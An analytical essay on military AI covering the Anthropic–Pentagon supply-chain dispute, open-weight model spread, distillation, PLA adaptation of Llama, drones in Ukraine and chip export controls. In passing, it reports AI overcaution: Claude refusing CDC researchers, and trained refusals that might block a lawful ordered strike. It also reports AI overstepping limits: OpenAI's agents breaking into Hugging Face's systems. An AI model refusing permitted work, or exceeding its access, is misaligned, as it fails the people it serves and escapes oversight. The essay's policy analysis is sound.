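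American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of the two court cases. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for these customers allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months, then cleared it to support secret work. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI won similar ones that summer.

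### Private money and military money

The Atomic Energy Commission paid for everything its contractors used, whereas AI companies build mostly with private money. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. By comparison, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put total American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and China's at an estimated $314 billion.

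The comparison is loose because the four companies' data centres also run online shops, search engines and office software, while military budgets also pay for wages, fuel and ships. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomous systems is a closer match. It was $13.4 billion, mostly for uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles. That is less than 2 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend.

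The Pentagon was a small direct customer for Anthropic too. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and in November 2026 the company went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the Pentagon has influence over the thousands of companies that sell to it. Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), many times the value of the original agreement.

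### Starlink and Microsoft

A supplier has the most power over a customer when it runs the service itself. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, sent terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Starlink is not an AI system, but Ukrainian units came to depend on it, including to steer drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats. Starlink did not work there, and Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn the service off during the attack, but corrected this after publication. In both accounts, a private person in another country decided where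 Ukraine's weapons would work.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones. That June the Pentagon announced it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the US government a contract it could use to bargain over coverage. SpaceX's control over access later helped Ukraine. In early 2026 the company and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using terminals bought through middlemen.

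In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report, and announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data elsewhere. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel.

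Microsoft could act because the services ran on its machines. But it had promised not to read customers' data, so it relied on reporters to learn that a customer might be breaking its terms. A customer could also leave fairly easily if another cloud provider was available. Ukraine had no real substitute for Starlink in 2022, so Musk had far more influence over Ukraine than Microsoft had over Israel.

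### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all of its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a department-wide policy.

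Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for this work, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. If a program can combine millions of individually harmless records into a profile of each citizen, a rule against unlawful surveillance may not prevent that. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose.

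The Pentagon replied that the elected government decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, a commander could have had to wait for the company's answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

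A second incident increased the mistrust. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon took the question as a warning that the company might interfere. Amodei later told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and the government did not identify any step the company had taken to stop it.

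In November 2026 Michael described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. The two limits at issue in court were much narrower, and RedState, which is broadly sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that the company allowed weapons development.

### The designations of February and March 2026

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for vendors whose products might endanger government systems. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

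Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This would have applied, for instance, to an aircraft maker that used Claude only for payroll.

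Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, from September 2025.

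### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the determinations separately because appeals under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
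| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, and the D.C. Circuit did not dispute this | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Result | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Congress had passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign suppliers, and the Pentagon's instructions applied it to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company entirely. The government admitted procedural errors. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the two announcements of 27 February.

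Lin went further and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and had later discussed working with it on Mythos, a model whose major uses included finding software vulnerabilities. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers, but objected to the penalties it had added.

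The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing the war then under way with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June after the company responded.

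Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion of 25 September. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. He read FASCSA as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motives, and he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's were noble. The majority also concluded that Hegseth excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. It excused the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice because it thought an earlier hearing would not have changed the decision.

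The evidence of unreliability was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents: Claude refused to answer researchers at a federal agency, and Anthropic objected to a possible military operation. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The court's majority asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

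Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress was concerned with deceptive or subversive interference. Anthropic had openly told its customer what the product would not do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether, under the majority's reading, a cloud provider would become a security risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who does not pay.

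The dissent seems to have the better argument about the statute's meaning, though "extract data" is in the same list and does not always imply malice. The disagreement about retaliation is harder to settle. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term clearly set off the dispute and would alone explain why the Pentagon chose another supplier, but it does not explain well a ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin reviewed that ban and the D.C. Circuit did not, which partly explains their different conclusions.

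### After the rulings

Both judgments can stand. Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude in unrelated parts of their business, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

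In October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said only that it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the uses that Anthropic refuses. His answer may leave room for other work, such as finding security flaws in software. Removing Claude during a war was evidently not easy, since the military had continued to use it in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

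On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November.

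### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It claimed to have the same red lines as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions about people. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI relied heavily on technical protections. It would run the model on its own cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

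Google's agreement, which the news site The Information described in April 2026, gives the supplier less control. It allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. It states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so the statement about surveillance and weapons is closer to an expression of intent than to a limit Google could enforce.

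On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. Oracle soon joined them. The Pentagon did not publish the contracts, so outsiders have to compare them using company statements and press reports.

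| | Uses allowed | Who controls the safety settings | What the supplier can do about a use it opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms before the dispute | Most national security work, but not the two refused uses | Anthropic, when it trains a model | Rely on the contract, with no technical means of stopping the use |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | All lawful purposes, with limits partly tied to existing rules | OpenAI | Change its safety systems, or end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it |
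| Google, April 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | Google, but it must help to adjust them on request | Raise concerns, with no veto over lawful operations |

Anthropic had the strictest written terms, but OpenAI may have more practical ability to stop a use because it hosts the model. How much that ability matters depends on whether OpenAI would use it against its customer. After what happened to Anthropic, any supplier considering this would have to expect a similar designation. Nvidia and Reflection AI are known for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and a supplier has little control over a copy the customer already has.

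### Before and after delivery

A supplier has the most control over a model before delivering it. The supplier chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and tests the result. The customer can also test the finished model, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers do before approving each new version of Claude. But tests only sample a model's behaviour, and neither the supplier nor the customer can list in advance everything the model will refuse or get wrong.

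A supplier's control over a model after delivery depends on where the model runs. Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic could not enter, so Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before replacing the old one. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, so the remaining concern in court was what the company built into the model beforehand. If a supplier hosts the model itself, as OpenAI planned to do, it can change filters or cut off access at any time.

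No supplier has the right to order or cancel an attack. Anthropic accepted this in its 26 February statement, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A supplier can still influence those decisions, because a model that recommends targets badly, or refuses to analyse some of the evidence, changes the recommendations and analysis a commander receives.

Usage terms are a weak form of use control. Unlike a permissive action link, a contract clause doesn't block a prohibited use, and if a customer breaks it on a classified network, the supplier may never find out. A trained refusal is more like a lock, because it takes effect at the moment of use and works without monitoring. But the supplier designs it, it may block permitted uses or allow prohibited ones, and no one in the chain of command has a code that reliably overrides it. The model might refuse to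 help plan a strike even if the president ordered it and everyone involved agreed it was lawful.

This is the always/never dilemma, with a company now involved. The Pentagon feared that the model would fail to work when properly ordered, and Anthropic feared that it would kill people who should not have been targeted. Katsas described both dangers in his closing passage and concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance them. American presidents balanced the same dangers for nuclear weapons, but in that case the government also owned the locks on the weapons.

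### Did the state lose control?

Unlike the contractors that ran government-owned nuclear sites, Anthropic owns its models, paid for them mainly with private money and sells them to other customers. It could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon could not legally treat the model as its own property. The state has lost the control over development that it had in 1950.

The government has kept control over much else. Hegseth set one contract standard for every AI supplier and found several companies willing to meet it. When Anthropic refused, the government removed it from military work, and an appeals court upheld the removal. Even the court that ruled against the government agreed that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked. Anthropic's refusal ended its own role but left the Pentagon free to pursue both uses with other suppliers, so the company did not gain the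 veto Michael feared.

This kind of control depends on competition. If only one company could make a model good enough for some military task, the Pentagon would have to accept its terms, compel it under the Defense Production Act or do without. Hegseth threatened to use the act but did not, so no court has decided whether the government could force a company to retrain a model or remove the model's refusals. Compulsion might also work badly, since the government would still depend on the company's engineers to do the work well.

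Changing suppliers also does little to make models more predictable. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust the people who made Claude. General Electric kept using the same reactors when it replaced DuPont at Hanford, but when the Pentagon removed Claude, it had to move the work to different models, and its staff would have to discover those models' own refusals and errors.

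## 2022 to 2026: open models, cheap drones and scarce chips

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to use Claude. The maker of an open-weight model can't refuse users this way because it has published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, retrain it or remove its refusals, even if this breaks the maker's terms. Cheap drones have also spread widely since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The chips needed to train the best models are much scarcer, and the United States has tried to keep them from China.

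### From one owner to many

A company first trains a model at great expense. The model spreads when the company publishes the weights, a thief copies them, or a rival trains an imitation. Other people then run the model or the imitation and adapt it to their own purposes.

| Stage | Hardware | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | Thousands of advanced chips for months | Trillions of words, plus specialised examples | A large expert team |
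| Copy the weights | A portable disk | None | Almost none for a public download; expert hacking or an insider for a theft |
| Imitate a model | Enough chips to train the imitation | Thousands to millions of the original's answers | Experienced engineers |
| Run a copy | One graphics card for a small model, one server for a large one | The user's own documents or images | Competent technicians |
| Adapt a copy to military work | From one card to a few servers | Military examples, often secret | Engineers, and officers who can judge the results |

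The stages after the first need far less hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, does roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour at 40 per cent of its top speed. Two thousand H100s would take about 12 weeks to train Kimi K2.5 and about two and a half years to train GPT-5, not counting failed attempts.

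Running a finished model mostly requires memory. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough to hold the model. Smaller models need far less memory, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

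Limiting a model's release to approved users can do little to stop its weights from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Stealing a closed model is harder, because the thief has to break into the company's systems or recruit an insider.

Engineers can imitate a strong model without breaking into its owner's systems, by asking it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these laboratories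 and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check its records. The White House made a similar accusation in general terms in April 2026 (AP, 2026), and in July it accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make its newer Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this, and the Chinese government says that American firms do the same thing.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had not narrowed on this measure.

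Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models only on cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

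CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open model at its release but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI was measuring how long ago closed models had been at GLM-5.2's level, and those models had improved sharply in April 2026. The Decoder reported that when the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models. By 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six to seven months for a newer version, GLM-5.3.

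A model six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported later in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

### How long a restriction would hold

Suppose a government bars a company from supplying its new closed model to foreign armed forces from its release on 1 March, but leaves open models unrestricted. If open models trail closed ones by four months, an open model of about the same ability will appear around 1 July, and any army will be able to download it. If officials instead start writing the ban on 1 March and need six months, it will take effect around 1 September, two months after the open model appears.

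The restriction could still be useful if it also covered later models, because the foreign army would then stay four months behind for as long as the lag lasted. Four months may be enough for a software company to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, but it would make little difference to an army that takes years to buy a system and train people to use it.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's open models did not pass that score until Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 on 20 April 2026, more than eight months later. But the scores are uncertain, and GPT-5's plausible range of 146 to 158 overlaps the range for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released only three months after GPT-5. A government would therefore count three months if it worried about any plausible equivalent, and eight if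 it wanted clear evidence.

Open models also depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. Meta did much to popularise open models, but it offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. If the leading Chinese companies did the same, open models' lag behind closed models could become much longer. The lag could also grow if open models depend on distillation and their developers lose access to the closed models they imitate. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, saying that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more independent than they are.

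The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Chinese military use

ChatBIT is the clearest case of an army's researchers adapting a model against its maker's wishes. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes how six Chinese researchers built it on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team wanted a tool that could gather intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban.

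ChatBIT may not have been very good. The team added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta vice-president called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already been trained. But the researchers did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

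Since then the PLA has turned mostly to Chinese models. Reuters, in an October 2025 review carried by The Jerusalem Post, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of procurement documents from three years for *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They found requests for DeepSeek-based systems to translate documents, compare images, command groups of uncrewed vehicles and support "psychological attack". In May 2025 one PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

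A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received or used. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and speed is little evidence that the assessments were good. The American State Department says DeepSeek has willingly helped China's armed forces, so in this case the PLA was probably not acting against the developer's wishes.

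PLA researchers have also imitated American models. In August 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* gives several examples. One military intelligence unit could not safely put classified material into a commercial service for regular use, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation, which passes on only some of a model's abilities, to shrink an image-processing model until it fitted on a drone. A drone needs only a few of those abilities, and the smaller model could support targeting even without a communications link.

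Open models also spread from China to the United States. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use little or no AI. The most common attack drone is a small racing-style aircraft carrying explosives. Soldiers call it a first-person-view, or FPV, drone because its pilot wears goggles that show its camera view. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, a little under $600 each. President Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024.

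Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones are also mostly conventional. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and usually fly to coordinates that operators enter before launch. In mid-2025 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 a month. A country can therefore build a large and destructive drone force without machine learning.

AI is mainly useful when an FPV drone loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, because it can steer the drone to the target the pilot has chosen on the screen. Ukraine made nearly 2 million drones in 2024 but bought only about 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, according to Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In July 2025 Auterion, an American and German company, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million,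 or some $1,500 per kit. Ukrainian firms have advertised simpler modules for around $100.

Bondar estimated that guidance over the last stretch of flight raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a plain drone costs $600 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs $4,000. Adding a $1,500 kit raises the drone's price to $2,100, but at a 75 per cent success rate each hit costs $2,800. The kit saves money only if the success rate is above about 53 per cent, while a $100 module would need a rate of about 18 per cent. The savings therefore depend on the success rates, which come largely from manufacturers, officials and units that like the technology. Weather, camouflage and the pilot's experience also affect these rates, and no independent body has published a large controlled comparison.

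The evidence that soldiers use autonomous drone software in combat is stronger than the evidence that it works as well as its makers claim. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones that coordinated among themselves when to strike. The company had also tested larger groups, including one of 25 drones, but those tests were only demonstrations. Ukrainian intelligence has examined wreckage of a Russian drone, the V2U, and says that it can search for and choose targets by itself. The wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer capable of running image-recognition software, but nobody can tell from the wreckage how often the drone picked the right target.

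Both armies also have a cheaper way to counter jamming that needs no AI. They connect some drones to their pilots with a thin optical fibre, which unwinds in flight and carries signals jammers cannot block. The fibre limits range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

### Armed groups

Non-state armed groups were using commercial drones long before the current war. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hamas used small drones against Israeli watchtowers and remote-controlled guns on 7 October 2023, and jihadist groups in Mali and Burkina Faso have since used them to attack soldiers. The Houthis in Yemen have larger, longer-range drones, but Iran has helped them, so their arsenal is weaker evidence of what a group can build alone.

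There is little public evidence that armed groups have used AI guidance in battle. In the most often cited case, a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces of Libya's internationally recognised government had hunted retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the side using it was a government with Turkish support.

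Armed groups' use of AI is clearer in propaganda. Islamic State supporters, for example, have made news-style videos with artificial presenters. A group that already builds FPV drones could probably add a simple guidance module, since the parts are small, cheap and sold for civilian robots. Making the module reliable under jamming would be much harder, because it takes skilled programmers, suitable training images and repeated tests. Ukrainian companies can get all of these through the war in their country.

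### Where the chips are

The hardware for training leading models is far more concentrated than drones or copies of open models. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the special memory the chips need. In a 2025 dataset covering perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's large AI computing clusters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

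The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in autumn 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and Washington tightened its rules in 2023 to cover them. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

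Washington has since loosened the restrictions on chips. In December 2025 it made it possible to sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. Under the detailed rules of January 2026, officials would consider each application separately, the buyer had to promise that the chips were not for military use, and China could receive no more than half the volume that American customers bought. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Beijing has meanwhile pressed its companies to use Chinese chips. According to McFaul and Bresnick, dozens of bills to change the controls were before Congress in April 2026, but none had passed.

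McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls matter for the PLA because its best models come from civilian companies, which have trained many of them on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replies that the PLA cannot rely on American chips and does not need them. The documents count against the first part of his claim, since they show PLA units repeatedly asking for American chips. But they do not show how many chips arrived, and many of the same documents require Chinese technology.

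Smugglers have also got around the rules. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Some military uses need only a few chips. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted could comfortably run an open model, but would take nearly 29 years to train one like Kimi K2.5. Export controls can therefore slow the training of leading models while doing very little to stop an army from running a model that someone else has trained.

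### Chips and fissile material

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so some advocates of AI regulation hope to control chips in the same way.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What needs it | Every nuclear weapon | Training leading models, but not guiding a drone |
| Amount that matters | Kilograms | Thousands of chips to train a leading model, about eight to run a large open one |
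| Producers | Governments and companies in more than a dozen countries | Mainly one manufacturer, with machines from one supplier |
| Customers | Reactor operators, laboratories and armed forces | Businesses, universities and governments worldwide |
| How outsiders can find it | Radiation, at short range | A single chip gives no distinctive signal; a large data centre needs visible buildings, power and cooling |
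| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years before much better chips replace it |

Access to the most advanced chips is in some ways easier to restrict than access to plutonium. A country that wants plutonium can build a reactor and a plant to extract it, as North Korea did, whereas no country has yet reproduced the whole supply chain for these chips. Chips also have a short useful life, so a country that loses access falls behind within a few years. But factories ship millions of chips each year, mostly to ordinary customers, and no international agency tracks them as nuclear inspectors track declared plutonium.

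More importantly, each nuclear weapon contains its own fissile material, so a government that wants another bomb needs another few kilograms, whereas a trained model can be copied for almost nothing without using up any chips. Once the model's weights are public, controls on training chips cannot undo the release. They can only make it harder for others to train the next model or to run many copies of this one at once.

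### What armies and armed groups can get

Almost any army and many armed groups can get ordinary attack drones. Simple AI guidance is becoming available to any army with competent engineers, though it may not yet work reliably in battle. Anyone with a server can run open language models that translate, summarise reports, write software and help find security flaws, and a good graphics card is enough to run smaller ones.

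The strongest closed models are available only on their makers' terms or by theft. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can train models near that level. A working targeting system like Maven is also hard to buy or download. An army can copy a model in an afternoon, but it needs years to build up the satellites, secure networks, labelled military images and staff who know when to distrust the results.

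## 2018 to 2026: AI inside the chain of command

Even with good software and staff who know when to distrust it, an army has to decide who may act on the results. AI could shift that authority up to a leader who can see and direct more of the force, or down to a unit or machine that acts without further approval. Armed forces are trying both. The US military is putting targeting data on maps that a headquarters can see in full, and is also paying for drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

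### Orders written in advance

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Whoever activates it accepts in advance that it will attack targets nobody has yet seen. This is close to predelegation. Like Eisenhower, armed forces do it because there may be no time to ask for approval or no working communications link.

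A commander receives the conditions for using weapons in words and has to interpret them. He can make some sense of a phrase like "the urgency of time and circumstances", but a computer can't apply it until someone replaces it with numbers, such as a speed, a distance and a minimum confidence score. Machine learning makes the conditions harder to pin down. When software learns to recognize tanks from thousands of pictures, its engineers choose the pictures and the score at which it reports a tank, but they have to infer from tests what rule it applies.

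| | Commander with advance authority | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the conditions | Words | Numbers, and patterns learned from examples |
| Who sets them | Political leaders and senior officials | Military staff, engineers and the officer who activates the weapon |
| A case nobody foresaw | The commander can hold fire, ask someone or disobey | The weapon applies its conditions anyway |
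| How the permission ends | Contact with the leader returns | A recall over a working link, or a time or area limit set beforehand |
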